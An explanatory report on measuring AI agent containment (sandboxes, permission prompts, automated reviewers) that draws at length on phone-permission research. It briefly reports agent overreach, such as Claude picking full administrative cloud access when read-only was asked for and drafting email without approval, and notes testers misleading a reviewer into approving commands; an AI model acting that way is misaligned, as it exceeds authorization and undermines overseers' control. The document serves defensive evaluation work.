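# Measuring the tradeoff between agent autonomy and containment in deployed systems

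## Agents, permissions and sandboxes, and what can be measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send messages. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives it the tools, carries out the actions it requests and applies the permission settings. Each action the agent requests is a tool call. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro are harnesses for programming.

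An agent on a programmer's own machine can in principle do whatever the programmer can do there, including deleting the project or leaking passwords. Products therefore include some containment, meaning any limit on what the agent can reach or do, whether the operating system, a rule or a person enforces it. These limits can also block or delay useful work. An agent without network access can't download a missing library, and an agent that must ask before each command can't continue while its user is away.

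Overreach and prompt injection are two risks that justify containment despite its drawbacks. Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user's task required or authorized. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a web page or file so that an agent reading it will follow the attacker's instructions.

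### One task, from request to finished change

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, use this task to show where Kiro used to stop for approval: before running the tests, before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. Codex draws the lines elsewhere. If the fix also needs a library that the machine lacks, the path under its default settings runs roughly like this:

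1. The agent reads the test and the source file. The harness runs these calls at once.
2. The agent runs the tests. A test suite is a program and could do anything, so the harness starts it in a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system blocks files, network addresses or privileges outside a set boundary. The tests stay inside the boundary and nobody has to approve them.
3. The tests fail for want of the library, and the agent calls a package manager to download it. Codex keeps the network off by default, so the operating system blocks the connection, whatever the model intended.
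4. The agent asks to run the command outside the boundary. The harness can show the user a permission prompt, a question that stops the software until the user allows or denies the action. Or it can pass the request to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place.
5. With the library in place, the agent edits the source file, which lies inside the project and needs no approval, and reruns the tests.
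6. To record the change in the project's history, the agent must write to the `.git` folder. Codex makes that folder read-only even inside the project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so this call meets the boundary too.

The choice of reviewer at step 4 does not change the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer reads a compact transcript and the exact request, then returns a decision with reasons. If the reviewer denies the request, the main agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

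*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the agent asked permission to take the other 720 outside it. The automated reviewer approved 713 requests and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found another way, and after three it stopped for the user. A human reviewer would have been interrupted 720 times. OpenAI labels the snapshot illustrative, and the ratios depend heavily on how much the sandbox allows.

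### What each arrangement protects

Asking the user to approve each action is the oldest arrangement. In Claude Code's Manual mode, only reads run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A user who reviews every prompt carefully can stop any action, including one that is harmful for a reason only the user knows. The protection is only as good as the user's review, and Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts.

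A sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a default in which commands can write only inside the project and contact only approved domains, but can read nearly the whole computer. Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys, and if it could write anywhere, it could alter system files to regain network access. The sandbox doesn't restrict what commands do within these limits, so a command can still wreck the project, and data can leave through an approved domain such as `github.com`.

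Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the file-editing tools and any add-on servers run outside it. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper around the whole process, though these mostly take more setup. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

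With a standing rule, the user or an administrator decides in advance to allow, ask about or block a whole class of actions. Allowing `cargo test`, which runs one project's tests, gives the agent little extra power, but allowing every command that begins with `python` removes nearly all limits, since a Python program can do whatever the user can. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had the `python` rule. One settings file allowed the agent to start a second instance of Codex with its protections turned off.

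Products differ in which actions they send to automated review. Codex's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Claude Code's "auto mode" doesn't require a sandbox. The harness first applies the user's rules, then allows reads and most edits within the project, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. Kiro's reviewer checks any action that no rule covers and refers doubtful cases to the user.

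The reviewers also get different evidence. Codex's reviewer gets the output of earlier tool calls, but Anthropic removes that output from its classifier's input so that text on a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. Without that context, the classifier blocks some deletions only because the target was named in the removed output.

Any such reviewer has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of actions it should block that it allows, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Neither is zero in practice. Testers at OpenAI misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to give firm guarantees.

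Finally, the user can turn the permission checks off. Claude Code calls this `bypassPermissions`, Codex calls it "Full access", and Kiro calls it `trust-all-tools`. A few checks still apply in Claude Code, such as rules that block an action outright and, by default, a confirmation prompt before the agent deletes the home directory. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments, where the isolation provides the protection.

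### The range of designs

Researchers have proposed many more arrangements than companies have shipped. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It sorts the systems by how the user states a policy, how the software turns that statement into an internal policy, and how it enforces the result.

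Systems differ in how much of the policy users specify themselves. At one end, the user states nothing and a model predicts the policy from the task. *AC4A* (2026) turns a plain sentence, such as a request to grant access to the calendar for July, into a formal permission that the user can check and edit before it takes effect. AgentSpec goes further and lets users write their own code as the policy.

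The proposals have three recurring aims: little work for the user (12 systems), policies with a formal footing (11), and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgment (12). No system fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The sample was hand-picked and labelled mainly by one author, so these counts show the range of designs better than how common each one is.

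The same researchers then tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended toward one of two extremes, either asking the user often or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

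The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under its "Needs approval" setting. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Codex was more transparent because it had an explicit switch for automated review, but the switch applied to every tool in a session at once.

This finding needs two qualifications. The researchers could not inspect closed software, so they inferred how it works from its behavior. Their categories also concern what users can specify, so they hardly cover the sandbox. The two extremes are a fair description of chat assistants, but coding agents have the sandbox as a third option. In OpenAI's snapshot, it spared the user more than nine-tenths of the possible questions.

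The defaults have since moved toward automated review. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations under its health-data configuration. Kiro added its automated reviewer in November 2026 but left it off by default.

### Four quantities

Comparing such arrangements requires running the same tasks under each and recording the tasks completed, the money and time spent, the human attention used, and the harm done.

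The first two measure a restriction's capability cost, which is how many fewer tasks the agent completes, or how much more money and time each task takes. Automated review adds to this cost because each check is an extra model call, which takes time and, on some plans, money.

The first measure of how much human attention an agent requires is its approval load, the number of human approvals it needs over a set of completed tasks. The time each approval takes must also be measured, because ten careful readings require more attention than ten glances.

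Measuring harm requires grading the severity of incidents as well as counting them. In reviewing flagged sessions, Anthropic graded severity from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible damage to the whole company. A separate scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which distinguishes overreach by the agent from a bad decision by the user.

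*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with separate scores for the completion of required actions, the overreach blocked, the number of prompts and the total time users spent intervening.

It is tempting to fold everything into one number. An invented example, with the same 100 tasks under three arrangements, shows the trouble:

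| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Model cost | Prompts | Harmful actions carried out |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| No checks | 90 | $100 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask for each action | 90 | $100 | 1,500 | 4 |
| Sandbox, no exceptions | 70 | $110 | 0 | 1 |

A manager could score each arrangement by its completed tasks minus a fixed penalty for each harmful action. With a penalty of one task, asking scores 86, no checks 84 and the sandbox 69. With a penalty of ten, the sandbox scores 60, asking 50 and no checks 30. The ranking depends on the size of the penalty, which the manager has to choose because it can't be derived from the table.

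The score's second defect is that it leaves out the time people spend answering permission prompts. At ten seconds each, 1,500 prompts take more than four hours. The score ranks asking for permission above running without checks at any penalty for harm, because both complete the same number of tasks and asking lets less harm through. Harm alone would be a worse measure, since an agent that refuses every task does no harm.

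The four quantities also affect each other. Trębacz and colleagues describe how users worn down by prompts switch to full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they do not understand. An afternoon's trial with fixed settings would measure only the lost attention. In real use, that lost attention also leads to some harm a few weeks later, when the same people have switched the prompts off.

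A reviewer's errors affect the outcome in a similar way. Missing a harmful action can lead to harm, while wrongly blocking an acceptable one may prevent the agent from finishing its task or only make it find another way. Inside OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of all denials.

### What counts as an informed grant

A count of approvals shows how often people clicked, but not whether they knew what they were allowing. Most of the case for asking people for approval depends on their knowing this. An informed grant is an approval by someone who noticed the request, understood its effect and wanted that effect.

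Each part can fail without the others. A user working in another window clicks "allow" without noticing the question. Another reads the command `git config core.hooksPath .nohooks` carefully but does not know that it turns off the project's automatic checks. Giri and Raina show Kiro's reviewer blocking this command. A third user knows that a command will publish unfinished work and would rather it didn't, but approves it because the agent will otherwise stay idle. The usage log records all three as approvals.

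Phones are the closest precedent. There too, software written by strangers requests access from an ordinary person, and an operating system enforces the answer. Phones have used two kinds of permission. An install-time permission is one the user grants when installing an app, by accepting a list of permissions all at once. Android originally worked this way. A just-in-time permission, also called a run-time permission, is one the app requests when it first needs the access.

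Researchers have spent more than a decade testing whether people notice, understand and want the permissions they grant on phones. Agent designers have borrowed the phone interface. In Michael and Roesner's survey, five of the 21 proposals and four of the five commercial agents let users pick from a fixed phone-style menu, with options such as always, once or never.

Phone app permissions are a weaker precedent for what the user approves. A phone app's developer writes the code in advance and picks the app's permissions from a fixed list. An agent chooses its actions during the task, may choose different ones on a second run, and can do almost anything a shell command can do. It also cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in the material it reads.

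Agents also require far more decisions than phone apps, which typically ask once for each kind of access. Anthropic estimates that a developer who reviews by hand makes dozens or hundreds a day. Saving an answer as a standing rule reduces that number but makes it harder to know what has been allowed. A user who gives an app access to the camera at least knows which device it can use, but letting an agent run every command that begins with `python` means approving programs it has not written yet.

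## Testing whether phone users notice and understand a request

Until 2015 Android relied on install-time permissions. The developer declared them in a file packaged with the app, and the official store listed them on the last page before installation, where the user could still cancel. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, according to *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012). The store grouped them under large headings such as "Phone calls", with a smaller label for each permission, such as "Read phone state and identity". Tapping a label opened a longer explanation.

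This list mattered a great deal because Google did not review apps before they entered the store. According to Android's documentation, the purpose of permissions was to "inform the user of the capabilities [their] applications have". Android's designers showed the list at installation because they expected people who faced too many prompts to start saying OK to all of them.

Other researchers had already guessed that users ignored the list. Felt and colleagues tested this using a model from research on warning labels, in which a warning works only if people notice it, understand it, believe it, care about it and act on it, in that order. They measured attention, comprehension and behavior in two studies with different weaknesses, so that each could check the other.

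### Who noticed the list

The first study was a survey of 308 Android users in September 2011. The researchers recruited them through advertisements inside apps and paid them with a free song. They asked users what they had looked at before deciding on their last download, with options such as reviews, screenshots and permissions, and 17.5% ticked permissions. The true share could be lower, because people exaggerate their interest in security, or higher, because some may read the list without knowing that its entries are called permissions.

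For the second study, the researchers met 25 users in a coffee shop, supposedly to talk about how they choose apps, and hid their interest in security. Participants used their own phones to install a parking app, and then a coupon app while saying aloud what they were considering. All the top-ranked coupon apps requested several permissions. The researchers recorded whether each participant tapped or mentioned the list of permissions, and asked what had been on the page after it was gone. They counted participants as having looked at the list if they said so at the time or could give details afterwards, even if they described the permissions in other words, such as "little warning things".

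The researchers excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the remaining 24 participants, four (17%) had looked at the list of permissions. Another ten (42%) knew that the page listed permissions but had not looked, and three of these said they used to read the list but had stopped. The other ten (42%) did not know that the list existed, and two of them had mistaken it for legal terms.

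The match between 17.5% and 17% is partly luck. The 17% comes from four people out of 24, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. A much safer conclusion is that most people didn't look.

Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012), in *A Conundrum of Permissions*, reached a different conclusion about whether users pay attention to permissions after interviewing 20 users in Pittsburgh and Seattle. Half of them mentioned the permissions page before the interviewer did, and many said they read or skimmed it fairly regularly, so the paper's abstract describes the page as generally read. The findings probably differ because these interviews recorded what people said they did, whereas the coffee-shop study recorded an actual installation.

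Kelley and colleagues also noticed that double-tapping the store's price button skipped the page and accepted everything on it.

### How to score understanding

Each survey respondent also took a quiz of three questions drawn at random from eleven. Each question showed one permission as it appeared in the store and offered four possible meanings, plus "none of these" and "I don't know". Felt and colleagues marked an answer correct only if the respondent ticked every true meaning and no false one. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight (2.6%) got them all right.

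Requiring three entirely correct answers is a harsh way to score. Even someone with a 70% chance of getting each question right would fail about two times in three. Of the individual answers, 21% were entirely correct, but 53% included at least one true meaning. On one question about text messages, none of the 54 respondents gave an entirely correct answer, yet 30 knew that the permission let an app read messages they had sent. Many of them may have stopped after ticking one true option.

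The answer key can also be wrong. The researchers learned only later that any app could view and change the photo library without a permission, so they had to correct the key for the camera question.

In the coffee shop they used another method. Each participant opened the permissions of an app they had recently used and explained them in their own words. On average, 39% of a participant's explanations were correct. For the five permissions that came up most often, the two methods give very different results:

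| Permission label | Entirely correct in the quiz | Correct in the user's own words |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Full Internet access | 11% of 109 | 68% of 22 |
| Modify/delete SD card contents | 15% of 92 | 47% of 17 |
| Prevent phone from sleeping | 33% of 81 | 54% of 11 |
| Read contact data | 13% of 86 | 0% of 11 |
| Read phone state and identity | 5% of 85 | 0% of 20 |

The two tests used different participants and grading, so the gaps between the columns can't be interpreted precisely. Depending on the test, an evaluator could conclude that people understood the Internet access permission poorly or fairly well. Participants did badly on "Read phone state and identity" in both tests, which makes that result more trustworthy. This permission revealed the phone's unique identifier, which advertisers could use to track a person across apps. In the interviews by Kelley and colleagues, most people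 recognized that the permission covered the phone's state but missed the identifier.

Users often thought a permission allowed more than it did. In the coffee-shop study, 29% of the descriptions were too broad, nearly always because of the large heading. For instance, the permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". In the quiz, 35% of respondents knew it allowed calls, but 32% thought it allowed credit card charges. Such mistakes do some harm too, because people who believe every app gets dangerous access have little reason to read the list.

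Finally, Felt and colleagues asked each participant whether the app they had just discussed could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Of the four whose app could do it, three said it couldn't. Of the 21 whose app couldn't, 11 said it could, including one with some experience as an Android developer. To recognize that an app couldn't send messages, a user had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending them and that it was missing from the list. Someone approving an agent's command similarly needs to know what the command can't do as well as what it can.

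Kelley and colleagues asked participants to explain ten permissions as if to a less technical relative. Nobody understood all ten, and most people repeated the words on the label. One guessed that "coarse (network-based) location" was "like a satellite of some sort".

All 20 people also believed, or at least hoped, that whoever ran Android checked apps before they entered the store. Some described elaborate reviews that did not exist. Someone who believes apps are checked has a good reason to skip the permission list, and a quiz on what permissions mean would not detect that belief.

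*Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User* (2019) misreports these figures. In the original results, 17% of participants looked at the list during one installation, 58% of the laboratory participants knew it existed, and 3% of all quiz-takers had a perfect score. The 2019 paper states that 17% of users were aware of the list and that only 3% of those had some understanding of it. That would be about one user in 200, whereas five of the 25 laboratory participants knew about the list and could correctly explain at least 70% of their app's permissions.

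### Whether asking at the moment of use helped

The iPhone has used just-in-time permissions since 2012, and Android has since 2015. A prompt that covers the screen is harder to miss than an app store page, though people can still dismiss it unread. The prompt also has room for fewer words, and one answer usually covers a group of related permissions.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, tested what phone users think permission prompts allow. They recruited 180 Android and 179 iPhone users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw four prompts and ticked everything they thought the app could do if they agreed. Only 6.1% got all four right (3.9% on Android and 8.4% on the iPhone). On both platforms, more than 60% ticked at least one thing the permission did not allow.

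The difference between this 6.1% and the earlier 3% does not show that understanding had doubled, because the newer quiz had four questions instead of three, covered groups of permissions instead of single ones, and drew on a different population. Across the ten Android groups, an average of 38% of answers were entirely correct, compared with 21% in the 2011 survey, but this comparison has the same problems.

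Scores varied widely between permission groups. On Android, 80% of answers about location were entirely correct, compared with 8% of those about contacts. The contacts score was low because most respondents missed that the permission also let an app add contacts or read the email address of their Google account. But 90% knew that it let an app read their contacts, which is enough to refuse the request if they only want to keep their address book private.

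The result for the phone permission is more worrying, because 76% of respondents did not know that agreeing also gave the app the phone's unique identifier. Android's prompt mentioned only making and managing calls. Both 2012 papers had found the same gap in the install-time list.

Better wording can help users understand a request. In a 2013 study, only 17% of participants knew that apps in the background could have the same access as the app on screen. Apple then added a button for allowing location only while the app is in use. In a later study, 83% of iPhone users understood that choosing "Always Allow" for location let the app read it in the background. The studies used different questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but users in the later study could read this information on the buttons.

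The newer system also created misunderstandings. An iPhone prompt includes a sentence from the app's developer explaining the request, and 55% of iPhone users did not know the developer had written it. Most of them thought it came from Apple's system. On Android, older apps could still get all their permissions at installation, but 38% of users expected such apps to ask again later.

Understanding a permission seems to modestly affect whether people grant it. In a second survey, Shen and colleagues asked 1,200 people whether they would allow requests from invented apps. When an app for paying utility bills requested their location, 74% of the Android users who understood the permission agreed, compared with 83% of those who didn't. People who understood were less likely to agree in five of six such comparisons, and three of these differences were statistically significant. One sentence in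 the paper reverses the direction of the effect, but the paper's table shows the direction reported here.

A user can also understand the prompt and still not know what will happen to the data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, explored 600 apps from the Chinese market by hand while recording which code used each permission. Developers gave no explanation for 15% of 1,031 requests. Of the explanations they did give, 28% left something out, most importantly that other companies' code inside the app also used the permission. One navigation app's developer explained that the app needed location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles, but an advertising component was reading the location too. The true share of incomplete explanations is probably higher, because a few minutes of testing won't trigger everything an app does.

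### Choosing a test

Self-report is the easiest method to use and the most prone to error. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, 57% of respondents claimed to have turned down an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked people in the coffee shop which app and why, only five of 25 (20%) could give details. The survey question also came right after the quiz, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

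Users' confidence that they understand a request does not show that they do. Most of the users in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) believed they knew why apps requested permissions. The researchers did not test whether the users were right, and they note that this confidence fits badly with the 6.1% in the quiz by Shen and colleagues. An evaluator who wants to know how far confidence exceeds knowledge should measure both in the same people.

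Observation doesn't rely on self-reports, but it is slow, so samples are small. Observers can also miss that someone has read a request silently. Having to think aloud may make people more careful than they would be at home.

Asking people what they remember can fill part of this gap if the question comes within seconds, such as asking what was on the page they just saw. People asked about an installation last month may guess. For *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) asked 157 people over six weeks to give their reasons immediately after answering real prompts. But people who expect a question after every prompt may pay more attention to the prompts than they otherwise would.

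A quiz works with large samples but can overstate or understate what people understand. It makes people study a prompt they might normally dismiss in a second, and its answer options remind them of things they would not have thought of. Both effects raise scores above what people know when they really click "allow". All-or-nothing marking lowers scores. Researchers can do better by deciding in advance which facts a person needs in order to refuse sensibly, and reporting the share who knew each one.

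A study needs to measure attention, understanding and action in the same people, whatever its method. In the coffee-shop study, five participants knew about the list and understood it well, and five had turned down an app because of its permissions, but only two people were in both groups. Of the other three who had refused an app, one could not explain any permission correctly. None of these methods shows whether people would catch a request they ought to refuse. Testing that requires planting such a request, as later tests of people supervising agents did.

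### Whether a careful few protect everyone else

Felt and colleagues suggest that most users may not need to understand permissions. The fifth of their participants who did could be enough, if they wrote bad reviews of apps that request too many permissions and others read them. That fifth was five of the 25 laboratory participants, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. In the survey, 71% of respondents had looked at reviews before their last download, and six of the laboratory participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. However, these findings don't show that the users who understand permissions are the ones writing reviews.

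Developers seem to respond when users complain. For *Short Text, Large Effect* (2019), Nguyen, Derr and colleagues collected 4.5 million reviews of the most popular apps on Google Play and found 5,527 about security or privacy. For 61% of these, a later version of the app used fewer permissions or less of the data and functions they protect. Apps with just-in-time prompts attracted such reviews 1.46 times as often as apps with install-time lists, so the prompts may have made people more aware of what apps were doing.

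The 61% overstates the effect of complaining, because about a fifth of all the updates analyzed were privacy improvements anyway. Chance is unlikely to explain everything, though, because roughly half of the complaints that the researchers could match to a version of the app were followed by an improvement in the next version. The share of such complaints also helped predict improvements in a statistical model that accounted for differences between apps. Still, three-quarters of the improvements had no matching complaint, and the researchers did not ask developers why they made the changes. The study also covers only very popular apps, where complaints are most likely to get attention.

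The bigger weakness is that these reviews are rare. Akgul, Peddinti and colleagues (2024), in *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews*, searched about two billion reviews from 2013 to 2023 and found 12.3 million about privacy. Privacy reviews rose from 0.5% to 0.8% of all reviews, but the share of them that concerned permissions fell from 19% to 8%. These figures imply that about one review in 1,000 concerned permissions at the start and one in 1,600 at the end. The researchers suggest that Android's permissions had improved, that developers were requesting fewer, or that other privacy worries had grown. The decline therefore can't show whether users understood permissions better.

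A shopper is unlikely to see a review that discusses permissions. Shen and colleagues read the 1,000 reviews ranked most helpful for one popular free game and found 14 about permissions. So although reviews may push the makers of popular apps to behave better, they are a poor way to warn people about to install those apps.

This protection is even weaker for agents. A review of a phone app is useful because everyone who installs the app faces the same requests, but an agent's next user may never see the same command. A careful user who spots a bad request can protect others only if the vendor hears about it and changes something users share, such as a default setting.

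## Testing whether decisions at the moment of use match what phone users want

A user can notice a permission request, understand it, and still approve something they do not want. To test for this, researchers must compare what a person granted with what that person would like the app to be able to do. The phone records the permissions granted, but researchers can learn what the person wants only by asking, and the answer depends on when they ask and how much the person knows by then.

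With install-time permissions, an Android user who disliked one permission had to give up the whole app. Run-time prompts removed that problem. In field studies, people refused about one request in six, mostly for reasons related to the app's purpose. After Android added an option to allow location access only while an app is in use, users chose it for two-thirds of location grants. But the phone still applies each answer in situations the user never considered, and people still approve some requests they dislike and often can't say later what they have granted.

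### What apps do out of sight

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, compared what people wanted with a log of what their apps had done. They modified Android to record each time an app used something protected by a permission, and whether the user could see that the app was running. They lent phones to 36 people to use in place of their own for a week. The recruitment advertisement did not mention privacy or security.

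The phones made 27 million such requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were harmless, such as checks on whether the phone was online. For 75% of requests, the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. Android displayed an icon when an app read the GPS sensor, but apps could also work out the location from mobile masts, nearby Wi-Fi networks or a position the phone had stored. The icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

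The researchers then looked at twelve permissions that earlier work had identified as needing a run-time prompt, mainly for location, text messages and browser history. Even with these alone, apps obtained sensitive data 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time.

The phones took occasional screenshots when an app used one of the twelve permissions, because asking participants questions during the week might have made them behave more cautiously. At the end of the week, participants looked at 10 to 15 of their own screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have prevented it. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one.

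Participants would have blocked 43% of requests from apps in the background, compared with 29% of requests from apps they could see. Another 250 requests were made while the screen was off, and participants would have blocked 50% of them, but the difference between screen on and screen off was not statistically significant.

About half of the unwanted requests seemed irrelevant to the app's purpose. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one participant wrote. Another third involved information that people considered too private. Participants' scores on two standard privacy questionnaires did not predict how many requests they would block, so a general survey of attitudes is a poor substitute for asking about particular requests.

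The 35% does not estimate how many requests people would refuse in practice. The software chose screenshots to cover a wide range of apps, so rarely used apps counted for more than they do in daily life. Blocking a request also had no consequences, such as a map failing to load. And people could misjudge what an app needed, so they might have allowed more requests if they had known the reason. The gap between visible and background requests is more trustworthy, because the same people judged both kinds in the same way.

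### How one answer is reused

Phones avoid asking thousands of times a day by asking once. This design, called ask-on-first-use, works as follows:

1. A newly installed app has no access to protected data such as the user's location.
2. The user opens the app, which tries to read the location. The phone has no saved answer for this app and this permission, so it shows a prompt.
3. The user allows the request, and the phone saves the answer.
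4. When the app next tries to read the location, the phone finds the saved answer and lets it proceed without asking.
5. This continues until the user changes the setting. Android 11 and later also withdraw permissions from apps that have gone unused for months.

The saved answer identifies the app and the permission but not the situation. One of Wijesekera and colleagues' participants was happy for an app to read the location because it picked out the nearest stop from a long list. That is a good reason to allow access while looking for the stop, but step 4 also allows it at night with the screen off, when the reason doesn't apply.

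Ask-on-first-use also prompts users when they are most likely to agree. As Bonné and colleagues note, Android does not let background services display a permission prompt, so the prompt always appears while the user is in an app. The phone then applies the answer to background access, which people are less willing to allow.

The gap between 29% and 43% shows the direction of this error but not how often it occurs, because the phones in that study ran an older Android without run-time prompts. To measure the error rate, an evaluator would record each person's first answer, sample later uses of the same permission by the same app, and count how often the person would have answered differently.

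A saved refusal can also be wrong. Someone who denies an app the microphone on the first day may want to send a voice message on the tenth. They will notice that the feature doesn't work and can change the setting, but users usually can't see when an approval has been wrongly reused.

Wijesekera and colleagues based their analysis on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the context it comes from. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) turns this into a practical rule that a user's answer to a permission request should apply to the same app and data only while the circumstances stay similar. Deciding which circumstances count as similar is hard, which led the researchers to try predicting users' decisions. The same difficulty applies to a coding agent's standing rule, because the rule records which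 command the user allowed but not what the user was trying to do.

### How people answer real prompts

In the six-week study by Bonné and colleagues, 157 people in the United States made 2,676 permission decisions on their own phones and denied 16% of the requests. Forty-nine percent of participants denied at least one request. The denial rate ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone.

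Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) repeated this on a larger scale in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*. They recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and regions through online advertisements, followed them for 30 days, and recorded 36,152 decisions, of which 16.7% were denials. Cao (2020) counts 1,780 participants in *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors*, a master's thesis on the same project. The two works use essentially the same data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

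Cao and colleagues conclude that the overall denial rate had barely changed in three years, but they compared participants in ten countries with an earlier study of participants in the United States alone. Their American participants denied 12% of requests, compared with 16% in the earlier study, while their participants in Argentina denied 25%.

Both studies asked people for their reasons straight after a decision, using nearly the same list of options:

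| Reason | Bonné and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| *Denied:* the app shouldn't need this | 41% | 23% |
| *Denied:* I can always grant it later | 40% | 27% |
| *Denied:* I don't use the feature that needs it | 35% | 25% |
| *Granted:* I want a feature that needs it | 68% | 37% |
| *Granted:* I trust the developer | 32% | 23% |
| *Granted:* the app won't work otherwise | 24% | 25% |

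These answers suggest that many people consider what a request is for, which is what run-time prompts were supposed to encourage. But a list of sensible reasons may also help people justify a tap they made without thinking. Even so, for 10% of grants in the American study, people said they had wanted the permission screen to go away.

Participants granted some permissions reluctantly. For 10% of grants, they indicated right afterward that they minded giving the app this access. In a survey at the end of the study, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the grants they were asked about.

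These results don't show that regret tripled, because the final survey covered a different set of grants, including some from before the study. It also described the data more concretely. For example, it asked about an app that could see the person's pictures, while the prompt had mentioned only storage. The survey asked hypothetically, without revealing that the app already had this access. Some people probably learned for the first time what they had agreed to. Evaluators who want to know whether people want a grant should therefore describe its effect, not just repeat the label on the prompt.

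Bonné and colleagues also compare the 16% of permission requests their participants denied with the 35% that Wijesekera and colleagues' participants would have blocked, and suggest that users may have become more comfortable granting permissions. Two simpler explanations are that the 35% includes background access, which real prompts never cover separately, and that a person who refuses a real prompt may lose a feature.

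Cao and colleagues asked people whether they had expected each request. People had not expected 28% of the requests, and they denied 27% of these, compared with 12% of the expected ones. They still approved nearly three-quarters of the unexpected requests, which by these figures accounted for about a quarter of all approvals. But an unexpected request can be welcome, and because people answered the question after deciding, those who had just refused may have been more likely to call the request unexpected.

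The thesis makes the stronger claim that people wrongly predicted an app's permissions 69% to 83% of the time. In most of these errors, the person expected a permission that the app did not request during the study. Some of those apps may have needed the permission for a feature the person never opened.

People who deny few requests may still care about privacy. Among the 1,027 participants who made more than ten decisions, 296 reported strong privacy concerns but denied fewer requests than average. People with strong concerns tended to expect a larger share of the requests they received (75%, compared with 69% for the others), so some of them may choose their apps more carefully.

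Both studies probably underestimate how often people refuse. Participants had to install a research app and give it accessibility access, which lets an app read what is on the screen. People who routinely refuse such broad requests would not have taken part.

The best evidence for offering finer choices comes from the roughly 11% of participants who had Android 10. This version added the option to allow location only while the app is in use, and two-thirds of location grants took that form. The denial rate was about the same as on older versions (17% and 15%), so the new option mostly replaced unlimited grants, not refusals. Without it, the log would have recorded many of these people as agreeing to background tracking. Participants also said they would have preferred 24% of their grants, across all permissions, to be temporary. Android 11 then added a one-time option for location, the microphone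 and the camera.

### Whether explanations improve decisions or only raise approvals

Developers can explain why they want a permission. In an online survey, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that people were significantly more likely to approve iPhone requests that came with an explanation (*The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*). Only 19% of requests in the roughly 4,000 iPhone apps they examined had one.

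Cao and colleagues seem to confirm this with real decisions. People denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without. However, many apps explain a permission in their own window, with buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now". If the user taps "Not now", the app doesn't trigger Android's prompt, so the denial rate doesn't include that refusal.

The researchers checked the English-language messages by hand and found 540 such refusals. They left these refusals out because only 15% of apps explained their requests, but those are the apps in the comparison. The 7.1% denial rate appears to be based on 1,804 explained requests, of which about 130 were denied. Adding the 540 would raise the denial rate for explained requests to about 28%, nearly twice the rate for unexplained ones. This figure is rough because one person may have dismissed the same message several times,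 but it means the study can't show whether explanations reduce refusals.

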